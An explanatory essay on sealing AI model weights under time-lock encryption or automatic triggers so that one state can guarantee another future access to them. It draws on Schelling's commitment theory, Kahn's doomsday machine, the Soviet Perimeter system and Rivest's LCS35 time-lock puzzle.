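# Time-lock encryption and automatic release triggers for guaranteed access to AI models

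## What is an automatic release of AI weights meant to guarantee?

In an automatic release of AI weights, one party gives another an encrypted copy of an advanced AI model, and the key becomes available on a set date or after a set event without anyone having to decide to release it. The aim is to make a promise of future access hard to break.

Suppose state A has frontier AI models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability, and state B has the engineers and money to build its own. B gives up its programme in return for A's promise that B will be able to use A's models. But A might change its mind. In five years it may have a new government, a dispute with B over fishing rights, or a lead so large that it no longer needs B's goodwill. By then B's research teams will have scattered, and B will be unable to restart quickly. A will already have what it bargained for, but will still owe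 B future access. B therefore wants an *access guarantee*, a promise that it will be able to use a model later, whatever A then prefers.

### A cut-off in June 2026

The worry is realistic. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed the US company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company complied by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says it could not screen out only foreigners at such short notice. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reported that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries,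 in sectors such as energy, water and health, already had access to Mythos 5 for finding flaws in computer systems.

Access returned in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 was still open only to approved US institutions when National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* set out the chronology later in July.

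Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day, so a company can keep a promise of access only as long as its government allows it. According to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), President Macron pleaded with Washington at the G7 summit the following week not to keep the best models to itself, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. A domestic industry is the natural insurance against a cut-off, but B has agreed to do without one.

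### What A hands over and what it holds back

Anthropic could switch its models off in an evening because its customers used them only through an API (application programming interface), a connection that carries requests to the provider's computers and brings back the answers. A model consists of *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Nobody can take the weights back once others have them. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report on models with published weights, stresses that others can copy the files indefinitely and cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

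If A handed over its weights on the day of signing, B's problem would be solved, but B would have the model unmonitored and A would lose its main means of holding B to its side of the bargain. An escrow is a compromise. Traditionally, a neutral third party keeps an asset until the agreed conditions are met. *Escrowed weights* are a copy of the weights deposited on such terms, usually encrypted. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. B can therefore keep the encrypted copy on its own premises without being able to use it until it gets the key.

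The two objects differ enormously in size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, speak of hundreds of billions to trillions of weights in a modern model. At two bytes per weight, a trillion of them fill two terabytes. A strong modern key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, so the file is some sixty billion times larger than the secret that opens it. The arrangement exploits this:

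1. A picks a random key K and encrypts the weights W with it, which yields a scrambled file C.
2. A encrypts K itself under the release mechanism, whatever that is. The result is the *wrapped key*.
3. A gives B both C and the wrapped key, and B makes as many copies as it likes.
4. When the mechanism permits, B recovers K from the wrapped key and uses it to turn C back into W.

Only K needs to be delayed. Ordinary encryption handles the two terabytes of weights at full speed, so the slow or complicated release mechanism has to handle only K's 32 bytes. B also receives the encrypted weights on the day of the deal, while A is still willing to send them, so A has no large download to block on the day of release.

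Encryption does not show B what is in the file. A could encrypt an older model, or random numbers, and B would not find out until years later. To prevent this, B's inspectors would need to test the running model at the time of deposit, watch those same weights being encrypted, check that the wrapped key contains the key A used, and keep a record that identifies the resulting file.

### Triggers and recipients

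A date, a missed signal or an event can trigger the release. *Timed release* covers any method that makes a key available at a set time and not before. A *dead-man switch* releases the key when some party stops sending a regular signal, the *heartbeat*. For B, the heartbeat might be the working AI service itself, so that cutting B off releases the key. An event trigger depends on a finding about the world, such as "A has refused B service for thirty days". A panel of people could make that finding. A *smart contract*, a program run by a blockchain, could also make it if it received the facts from an *oracle*, a service that reports outside information to such programs.

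These triggers differ in how much anyone has to know. A date trigger needs only a clock, or something that behaves like one. A silence trigger needs someone to listen for the signal and a rule for telling a hostile cut-off from a severed cable, and an event trigger needs someone to judge whether the event has happened. The date trigger is the simplest, but it fits B's concern worst. B wants the weights if A reneges, but a date trigger releases them even if A has kept its word, and if A reneges the week after signing, B must still wait for the date. Silence and event triggers fit B's concern more closely, but a mistake about what has happened can cause them to release or withhold the weights wrongly.

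A second choice is who can use the key K once it is released. If K is public, anyone who holds the encrypted weights can decrypt them. A can instead limit access to designated recipients, such as B, by encrypting K so that only B's private key can open it, then putting the result under the release mechanism. Public release is harder to suppress because no single recipient has to survive and keep its private key safe, but it also gives the model to A's enemies and to any criminal who has obtained the file. Designating B avoids this only as long as B protects both its private key and the decrypted weights, and if B loses the private key, the guarantee is void.

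### Four kinds of failure

*Early opening* means that the key becomes available before the agreed date or event, perhaps because someone has faster computers than A expected or has stolen part of the secret. A bears most of the loss, and B has an obvious motive to cause it. *Failure to open* means that the moment arrives and nobody can obtain the key. B bears that loss, and finds out when it no longer has a programme to return to. Precautions against one failure tend to make the other more likely. For example, spreading the secret among more holders, any of whom can release it, makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen.

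A *false trigger* releases the key even though the agreed event has not happened. If a storm takes down the link between A and B for a month, a crude dead-man switch releases the key, and A loses control of its model although neither side broke the agreement.

In a *regretted release*, the mechanism works as agreed, but by then the parties would have wanted to stop it. For example, a year after the sealing, researchers might discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, or a coup in B might install a government that neither A nor the old B would have trusted. Better engineering does not help, because no part has malfunctioned. It may even make the problem worse, because the features that stop A from blocking the release alone can also stop A and B from blocking it together. A makes its promise more credible by giving up the choice to stop the release, but doing so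 also makes a regretted release possible.

### What the key leaves out

A recovered key gives B the weights file, but B needs many specialised chips to use it, and these are scarcer than models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the US controls roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. A state that can cut off a model can often cut off the chips too. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the American firm Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China. The only public record was Nvidia's stock-market filing, according to National Law Review. Chip buyers had no more warning than users of Fable 5 would have a year later. Sales resumed in July 2025.

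Chips are not sufficient either. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, notes that donated hardware is useless without power, connectivity and engineers. The same is true of a donated key. B would therefore need to own a working data centre on its own soil before the release is triggered. Some agreements could make this difficult. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track AI chips and confine them to monitored uses. It permits running existing models, so B could in principle run the released weights in a monitored facility, but whoever controls that facility could also cut off B's access.

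The key also does not provide updates, security fixes or technical support. B receives the model as it was when it was sealed, and because the field moves fast, the model will be dated by the time B gets it.

The arrangement also leaves A free to keep using the original, improve it, or turn it against B. In an ordinary escrow, by contrast, the depositor has given something up and wants it back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines that kind of escrow as a way for the United States to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The United States would place money, assets or computing resources with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest doubt that returning the deposit on a fixed date would reassure anyone, since the United States could wait, collect it and then attack. Sealed weights with an opening date have a similar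 weakness, because A keeps its advantage over B until that date.

As one remedy, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction where it has little control, and use them remotely for as long as it behaves well. Hosting the chips would suit B, which could cut off US access if the United States misbehaved, and could potentially run the released model on them.

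### What published proposals say about access

Several recent proposals for international agreements offer states access to AI in exchange for restraint. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used) and attract other states partly by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Stauffacher argues that most countries will not accept a binding regime without credible access. He bases this warning on Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Much of the Global South believes that promise was not fully kept.

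The proposals differ on what form access should take. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists user applications, APIs and open-source models, as well as sharing computing power or profits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to what B wants. Partner states would jointly train a model, and its weights could then pass securely to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve it locally. AMC Insights (2026) favours a multinational partnership that guarantees its members access to its own models and gives them influence over how it trains them. A member with a vote needs a sealed copy less, though it still depends on its partners.

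The interests of A and B conflict over whether the provider can withdraw benefits. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can tie benefits to compliance with safety rules only if it can withdraw them, but warn that powerful states could use the same power to coerce others. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen points out that a provider can end API access at any time, and argues that benefits that are easy to revoke need more credibility behind them. He classes sharing frontier weights as "power-sharing", which goes beyond ordinary benefits, and thinks a state may need something on that scale before it gives up its own advanced AI programme. He also offers a less demanding safeguard, in which the restrained state halts its programme without dismantling it and can restart if the other side cheats.

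Automatic mechanisms appear at the margins of this literature, but for purposes other than guaranteeing access to a model. In a footnote, Justen suggests that parties could place valuables with a neutral third party or in a smart contract and lose them if they defect. Patell and Guest consider "automatic degradation", in which detecting a first strike would lock or destroy important assets belonging to the attacker. Both schemes would punish the party that breaks its word, but neither would give a working model to the party that relied on that word.

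None of these works proposes a timed or automatic release of AI weights. The idea combines parts that people developed and tried elsewhere: cryptographic puzzles, networks that publish keys on a schedule, leakers' encrypted archives, blockchain waiting periods and legal deadlines for opening secret files.

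## When does giving up the choice make a promise or threat credible?

Any mechanism that automatically releases A's weights takes a decision away from A, and A has to agree to that. A has a reason to agree, because B would otherwise doubt the promise of access and keep its own programme. Economists call this a commitment problem, where A loses a deal it wants because it would later be free to break it. If A can give up that freedom, both sides can gain.

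In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who gains by making it expensive for himself to give way. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who has seen the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

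The seller could still pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. A's promise has the same weakness if a person or company holds the key, because A could pay or order them to withhold it.

Threats raise a further difficulty because the party making one often has no wish to carry it out. A state threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, but once attacked it gains nothing by retaliating, and the attacker can foresee this. Schelling notes that when a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, so he advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement and tying the threat to visible acts with exact limits. He cites the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies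 and less to the others. Because the agency had not settled the basic amounts, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and the announcement had little influence.

A device can also remove a person's discretion. Schelling's examples include trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and bank vaults with time locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the vault until morning.

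### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme case of giving up the choice in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that the United States could build, for $10 billion, a device that would destroy all human life. Engineers might bury it thousands of feet down and connect it to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader could not hope that the Americans would lose their nerve, because no American would have to decide to retaliate.

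Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six properties, which the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. The machine does very well on the first three, and $10 billion was cheap beside a nuclear arsenal. Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, it looked ideal for deterring a direct attack, but he rejected it because it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Reliable human control would not satisfy him either, because it would give a few people the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than rely on the machine.

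He also imagined a more ambitious version, in which the computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviets broke any rule on a long list. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine, and the first rule on each list would presumably forbid the other side's.

Kahn asked how well his device would deter and, separately, what would happen if it went off. Both questions also apply to releasing an AI model, though that would do far less harm.

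### The Soviet Perimeter system

Kahn expected neither superpower to build a doomsday machine. In the 1980s, however, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, which could order a nuclear counter-attack after its leaders had died. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and with US officials who confirmed key details. His account gives these steps:

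1. In a crisis, the General Staff in Moscow sends a message to a radio bunker some 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it enables the bunker to act alone.
2. Instruments watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If they register both, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
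4. These rockets launch themselves and spend about thirty minutes flying over the missile fields, broadcasting the order to fire.
5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

The Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches, forty minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them.

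Thompson's account of Perimeter in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) relies largely on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build the system. It lay dormant until a high official switched it on. It then looked for evidence that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and, if it found any, checked for a working link to the General Staff. If the link worked and fifteen minutes to an hour passed without more signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three officers in the bunker.

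The accounts differ over how much these officers had to decide. Blair writes that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, as quoted in Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), calls the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker *could* launch, and so could refuse. He said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human.

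All sides agree that the leadership had to activate the system and that Blair's "small team" existed, but they dispute whether the team had a real choice. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any officer alone underground with a checklist and every sign that his country was gone would simply launch. Yarynich could not say what he would have done. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the public evidence comes mostly from former insiders and the Russian military will not discuss it. An officer who is free to refuse makes retaliation less certain, but he is also the last protection against a false alarm.

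### Why keep a deterrent secret?

The Soviets told the Americans nothing about Perimeter. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials under President Reagan knew of it, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of that period, had never heard of it. The Soviet military had not even told its own country's chief arms negotiator. A threat cannot influence people who do not know about it, so Perimeter could not deter Washington. By contrast, the United States spent three decades keeping aircraft aloft that could order a counter-attack if the command posts on the ground were destroyed, and it made sure the Soviets knew about them.

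Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter served to restrain the Soviet leaders. After the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed they would have only ten to fifteen minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who could not tell whether the radar showed missiles or geese might launch at once for fear of losing the chance. With Perimeter, he could switch it on and wait, confident that a real attack would bring retaliation even if it killed him. This explanation comes from former Soviet officials and presents the system favorably. It is consistent with the secrecy around Perimeter, but Thompson also reports another motive for that secrecy, the fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

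Sealed weights could reassure B in the same way. Suppose politicians in A start calling for an end to foreign access. Without a guarantee, B might restart its own programme immediately in case they succeed. If B trusts the sealed copy, it can wait. This only requires B to believe in the mechanism, whereas deterring a cut-off requires A to believe in it.

### A proposed American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, wanted the United States to consider an automated system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might strike six minutes after launch. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. They acknowledged that this would go further than Perimeter,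 because the system would assess the attack and choose the response itself. They also discussed mobile missiles, pre-emptive attack and placing weapons nearer to adversaries. They said their main concern was that existing plans ignored the shrinking time for a decision.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was neither new nor as severe as they claimed. Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives more warning. For decades, submarines off the American coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington, and American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. He objected to automation because an adversary has every reason to feed false information to the sensors before a crisis and destroy them once fighting starts, and an automated system might handle either even worse than people do. He preferred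 mobile command posts and backup equipment, or sending submarines to sea with sealed instructions from the president.

Lowther and McGiffin proposed two modes for the system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years after their first article. In manual mode the system would only advise the president, while in automatic mode it would carry out the chosen response. The president would tell the adversary when automatic mode was on. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would go to a human.

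Announcing the mode avoids Perimeter's secrecy, but the adversary has to trust the president's claim that the system is on, and the president can turn it off again. If A held a similar switch, B would have little more than A's original promise.

### A promise to B and a penalty on A

If A cuts off access and the mechanism then releases the weights, B gets a model it can run and A loses exclusive control of it. The release therefore keeps a promise to B and punishes A for breaking one. Nuclear retaliation benefits nobody by the time it happens, so an attacker may doubt that it will come, but B will very much want the weights. A would never release the key and B would use it on the first day, so the mechanism has to keep it from both of them until the trigger.

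Suppose that A would gain 10 by cutting B off, perhaps by winning a trade dispute, and would lose 50 if the weights were then released. Only the ratio of these numbers matters. If A believes that a cut-off would lead to release with probability *p*, it expects to gain 10 and lose 50*p*. It is better off keeping its word when 50*p* is more than 10, or *p* is above 20 per cent. The mechanism can therefore deter A even if A thinks it is far from certain to work.

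B needs a higher probability of release than deterrence requires. A 30 per cent chance should deter A, but if A cuts access anyway, perhaps because it misjudges its own interests, B has a 70 per cent chance of getting nothing. Deterrence may also work when the weights are of little use to B. Even if B has no chips to run them on, A may fear the release because of who else might obtain the file.

Accidents change the sum. Suppose the mechanism has a probability *q* of releasing the weights even though A has kept its word. A then expects to lose 50*q* if it behaves, and to end up with 10 − 50*p* if it does not. It prefers to behave only if

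50(*p* − *q*) > 10, or *p* > *q* + 0.2.

With a 5 per cent chance of accidental release, *p* must be above 25 per cent. In the opening chapter of his book, Schelling argues that threatening nuclear destruction may deter an enemy only if he can expect to be spared when he complies. Likewise, A has less reason to keep serving B if it thinks it will probably lose the weights anyway.

A date trigger is the extreme case because it fires regardless of A's conduct, so *p* equals *q* and the penalty disappears. The lecture notes *credible commitments* observe that a party bears a loss from its threat if the threat fails, and from its promise if the promise succeeds. If a cut-off triggers the release, A loses nothing as long as the threat deters and the trigger never misfires, but if a date triggers it, A loses the weights even when everything goes to plan.

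Accidents also affect whether A signs. If the chance of accidental release is 2 per cent a year, it is about 18 per cent over ten years. A's expected loss is then about 9, almost as much as the 10 it could gain by cheating once. A will sign only if B's restraint is worth more to it than that loss. Making the trigger more sensitive might raise *p* from 60 to 90 per cent and *q* from 1 to 10 per cent. A was already deterred at 60 per cent, so in this example the change adds nothing to deterrence and raises A's expected loss from accidents by 4.5. B would still want it, because B cares about receiving the weights. The design of a real switch determines how often a missed signal would set it off.

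### What the 20 per cent takes for granted

The gain of 10 and the loss of 50 will change over time. As the sealed model ages, A has less to lose from its release. When the loss has fallen to 20, *p* must exceed 50 per cent to deter A, even with no accidents, and when it is below 10, no probability is high enough. A would have to keep depositing newer models to maintain the penalty. The gain can also rise, so the deterrent is weakest in the crisis that B has most reason to fear. If A and B are close to war, A may value cutting B off at 60, and even certain release would not stop it.

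The penalty must also fall on whoever makes the decision. If a release had been the penalty for the June 2026 suspension, much of the commercial loss would have fallen on Anthropic, not on the government that gave the order. A government that cared little about that loss would have been hard to deter.

That government must also know about the mechanism. The ministers who sign the agreement will know, but their successors may not, just as Shultz did not know about Perimeter. The government must also believe that the mechanism works, and A and B may have different information about this. If A's engineers have left a hidden flaw in it, B will feel safe while A is not deterred. Both sides could get some evidence from regular rehearsals in which they seal a harmless file under the same mechanism, trigger its release and watch it open. WikiLeaks made a threat of release visible by publishing encrypted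 "insurance" files, but seeing such a file doesn't tell anyone whether its key will ever appear.

Openness makes sabotage easier if the mechanism depends on a few buildings or people, which may be one reason the Soviets said nothing about theirs. Cryptography helps because designers can publish how a system works and keep only the keys secret, though A could still target the keyholders. Schelling's remedy of many third parties works only if A cannot reach enough of them to stop the mechanism, so a hundred keyholders who all live under A's laws offer B little protection. Schelling also imagines institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. An escrow company with clients in many countries might have such a reputation to protect, but its own government could still overrule it, as Anthropic's did.

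Finally, the trigger must match the acts it is meant to deter. If release required thirty days without service, the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have gone unpunished, because service resumed after nineteen days. A could also avoid triggering release by slowing the service down, or by keeping B on an old model while everyone else gets the new one. For harms that come by degrees, Schelling advises dividing the threat into small steps, each easier to believe than one drastic punishment. A could deposit several models, with an older one released after a short interruption and the newest only after a long one. But more triggers would create more ways for a release to happen by accident.

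A harder problem is that B gains from a release, so it has a motive to fake a cut-off by disconnecting its own cable, or to provoke one by secretly restarting its programme. If every interruption triggers a release, A cannot suspend service to a B that has broken the agreement without also handing it the weights. If justified suspensions are exempt, somebody must decide which ones are justified. That brings back the discretion Schelling wanted to remove, and A can try to persuade whoever decides.

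## How does a time-lock puzzle delay a key, and how early can fast hardware open it?

With a time-lock puzzle, A gives B a long calculation whose answer unlocks the key, and sets its length so that B's computer will finish at about the agreed time. Once B has the puzzle, nobody else has to hold the key or decide when to release it, so A cannot block the release by switching off a service or by bribing or arresting someone.

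In 1993, on the Cypherpunks mailing list, Timothy May raised the problem of sending a secret into the future. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) introduced the puzzle as one solution. The paper suggested using such puzzles for, among other things, sealed auction bids, diaries closed for fifty years, and an escrow scheme in which a government could obtain people's keys only after a fixed delay.

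Rivest and his co-authors first considered encrypting the message with a short key and letting the recipient try every possible key. But a thousand computers can divide the keys among them and search a thousand times faster than one. The search time also depends on luck, since the right key might be the first one tried. They wanted a calculation in which each step needs the result of the step before, so that extra computers would not help.

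### Making and solving a puzzle

Their puzzle consists of squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Mathematicians write "x mod n" for the remainder after dividing x by n. To lock up a key K for T seconds, A does the following:

1. A picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n = pq. It also calculates φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
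2. A estimates S, the number of squarings per second that B's computer can do, and sets the number of squarings at t = TS.
3. A picks a random number a, smaller than n, and hides K by adding the result of squaring a t times: C_K = K + a^(2^t) mod n.
4. A gives B the numbers n, a, t and C_K along with the encrypted weights, and erases p, q and the rest of its working.

B squares a t times, subtracts the result from C_K, and has K.

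A would have to wait as long as B if it made the puzzle by squaring, but it can use p and q to calculate φ(n). By Euler's theorem, the powers of a mod n repeat every φ(n) steps if a and n have no common factor. A can therefore replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder e = 2^t mod φ(n) and calculate a^e mod n instead.

For example, take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77 and φ(n) = 60, and let a = 2 and t = 10. B's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. A gets the same answer by dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2^4 = 16. If K is 30, then C_K is 46, and B recovers K by subtracting 16.

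Numbers this small give no protection. The results repeat from the fifth squaring on, so B could spot the pattern and skip to the end. With randomly chosen primes hundreds of digits long, an early repeat is overwhelmingly unlikely. B could also easily factor 77 into 7 and 11 and use A's shortcut. A 2019 hacking contest included a copy of one of Rivest's puzzles, but with a weak n, and sectt's *Time Capsule* (2019) describes solving it by factoring n.

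If n has 2,048 bits and t is 80 trillion, the shortcut lets A finish with only a few thousand multiplications, which take a modern computer a fraction of a second. B must do all 80 trillion squarings.

### What is proved and what is only believed

Finding φ(n) from n is provably as hard as factoring n, so B cannot get A's shortcut without finding p and q. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could factor n quickly. Nobody has proved that A's shortcut is the only one, either. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to spread much of it over many computers. They also allowed for something that later proved important, that some parallel work might be possible within each squaring.

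A puzzle could use a hash function instead of factoring. A hash function scrambles any input into an output that nobody can predict without running the function. B would hash a starting value, hash the result, and so on for years. But A would have to do the same, because there is no shortcut to the end of the chain.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model*, examined whether a cleverer design could get round this. They treated the hash function as a black box that gives a random answer to every new question, and measured a puzzle's difficulty by the number of questions. Suppose A asks the box 1,000 questions to make a puzzle that takes an honest solver a million questions, one after another. An attacker with many processors can run the solver's program with made-up answers, put all of that run's questions to the box at once, and run the program again with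 the answers it has learned. A run can go wrong only if it uses a made-up answer to one of A's 1,000 questions. The attacker then learns the true answer, so at most 1,000 runs can go wrong. After 10,000 rounds of questions, instead of a million, the attacker's chance of success is at most ten percentage points below the honest solver's. It may need ten billion questions in total, asked in large batches.

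Therefore, no puzzle built this way can take a well-equipped solver much longer than the total work A put into making it. Squaring avoids this limit because A knows something about n, and hash functions offer no equivalent knowledge. Mahmoody and colleagues found a weaker puzzle, in which A can ask many questions at once to make it but B must ask them one at a time to solve it. The survey *Time-lock encryption* describes a similar scheme, in which A runs many hash chains in parallel and uses the end of each to encrypt the start of the next. With 120 processors, A could make a ten-year puzzle in a month. That would be expensive for an individual, but a state with frontier AI models could easily afford it.

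### The 35-year puzzle

The best evidence about how long squaring puzzles last comes from LCS35, which Rivest made in April 1999. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science had filled a time capsule for its 35th anniversary, to stay shut for another 35 years unless someone solved the puzzle first. LCS35 used a 2,048-bit n and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings.

In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he had arrived at that number. He estimated that a computer of the day, running a Java program, could do 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He assumed that computers would get 22 per cent faster each year until 2012, and 7.5 per cent faster each year after that. At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken about 840 years, so the 35-year estimate held only if computers improved as forecast and the solver kept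 moving to newer ones.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across LCS35 in 2015 and set one core of his home computer to work on it. WIRED's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that he told only very close friends, because anyone with a faster processor could have overtaken him. He finished on 15 April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts his computing time at three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. By then MIT had merged the laboratory into CSAIL, and Fabrot says CSAIL's director did not know the puzzle existed.

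A day after Fabrot emailed MIT, a second group, Cryptophage, wrote to say that it was about to finish. The collaboration, led by the former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, had started only in mid-March and solved the puzzle on 10 May.

The capsule stayed shut for 20 of the intended 35 years, so Rivest said in his talk that he had been "within a factor of two". But for most of that time nobody is known to have been working seriously on the puzzle. Once they started, Fabrot needed a tenth of the 35 years and Cryptophage about a two-hundredth. These shorter times should worry A, because B would have every reason to start on the first day.

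### Where the speed came from

Neither solver skipped a step. Both did all 80 trillion squarings in order, but each squaring took far less time than Rivest had expected.

Rivest's forecast implied about 65,000 squarings a second by 2019, but Fabrot averaged roughly 750,000. Rivest had expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz (ten billion clock ticks a second) by 2012. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* notes that they did not, mainly because such chips would overheat, but that they improved greatly in other ways. Fabrot also used GMP, a free library for fast arithmetic on very large numbers, instead of Rivest's Java program. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the processor and how much from the software.

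Others made the opposite error and overestimated how long the puzzle would take. In 2013, *Time-lock encryption* predicted that LCS35 would probably take far more than 35 years because clock speeds were no longer rising as they had. Fabrot began solving it two years later.

Cryptophage used an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip that its user can rewire for a single task. The chip took 70 nanoseconds per squaring, according to a message quoted in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019). At that speed, nearly twenty times that of Fabrot's computer, the whole puzzle takes 65 days.

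Much of this gain came from the parallel work within each squaring, which the 1996 paper had mentioned in passing. Squaring a large number by hand involves multiplying every digit by every other digit. These multiplications are independent, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can do them all at once. Adding up the results is harder to do in parallel because of carrying. In 999,999 + 1, the carry has to travel through every digit, and a chip squaring a 2,048-bit number spends much of its time waiting for carries.

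Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University designed the algorithm that Cryptophage used. In Jane Street's example with 1,024-bit numbers, the chip splits the number into 64 blocks of 16 bits and gives each block one spare bit. A carry then moves only into the neighbouring block and can wait there until the next round. To find the remainder after dividing by n, the chip adds up precomputed remainders from a table instead of doing the division.

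In 1996, Rivest and his colleagues assumed that consumer hardware was at most a small constant factor slower than anything an intelligence agency could get. By 2019, a home computer was nearly twenty times slower than a chip that anyone could rent. According to Jane Street, Amazon rented out a $5,000 FPGA card for less than $3 an hour.

### Newer puzzles and faster chips

Rivest issued a replacement puzzle, CSAIL2019, in May 2019. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and uses a longer n of 3,072 bits. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, so the puzzle should last until at least 2034, the original target year for LCS35.

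To finish in 15 years, a machine would have to do one squaring every 6.6 nanoseconds on average. Cryptophage's chip would need about 160 years, even if the longer n did not slow it down, and Fabrot's computer would need about 3,000. The new estimate therefore also assumes that hardware will get much faster, and it could be too long or too short. If nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the director of MIT's CSAIL will open the capsule in 2034 anyway.

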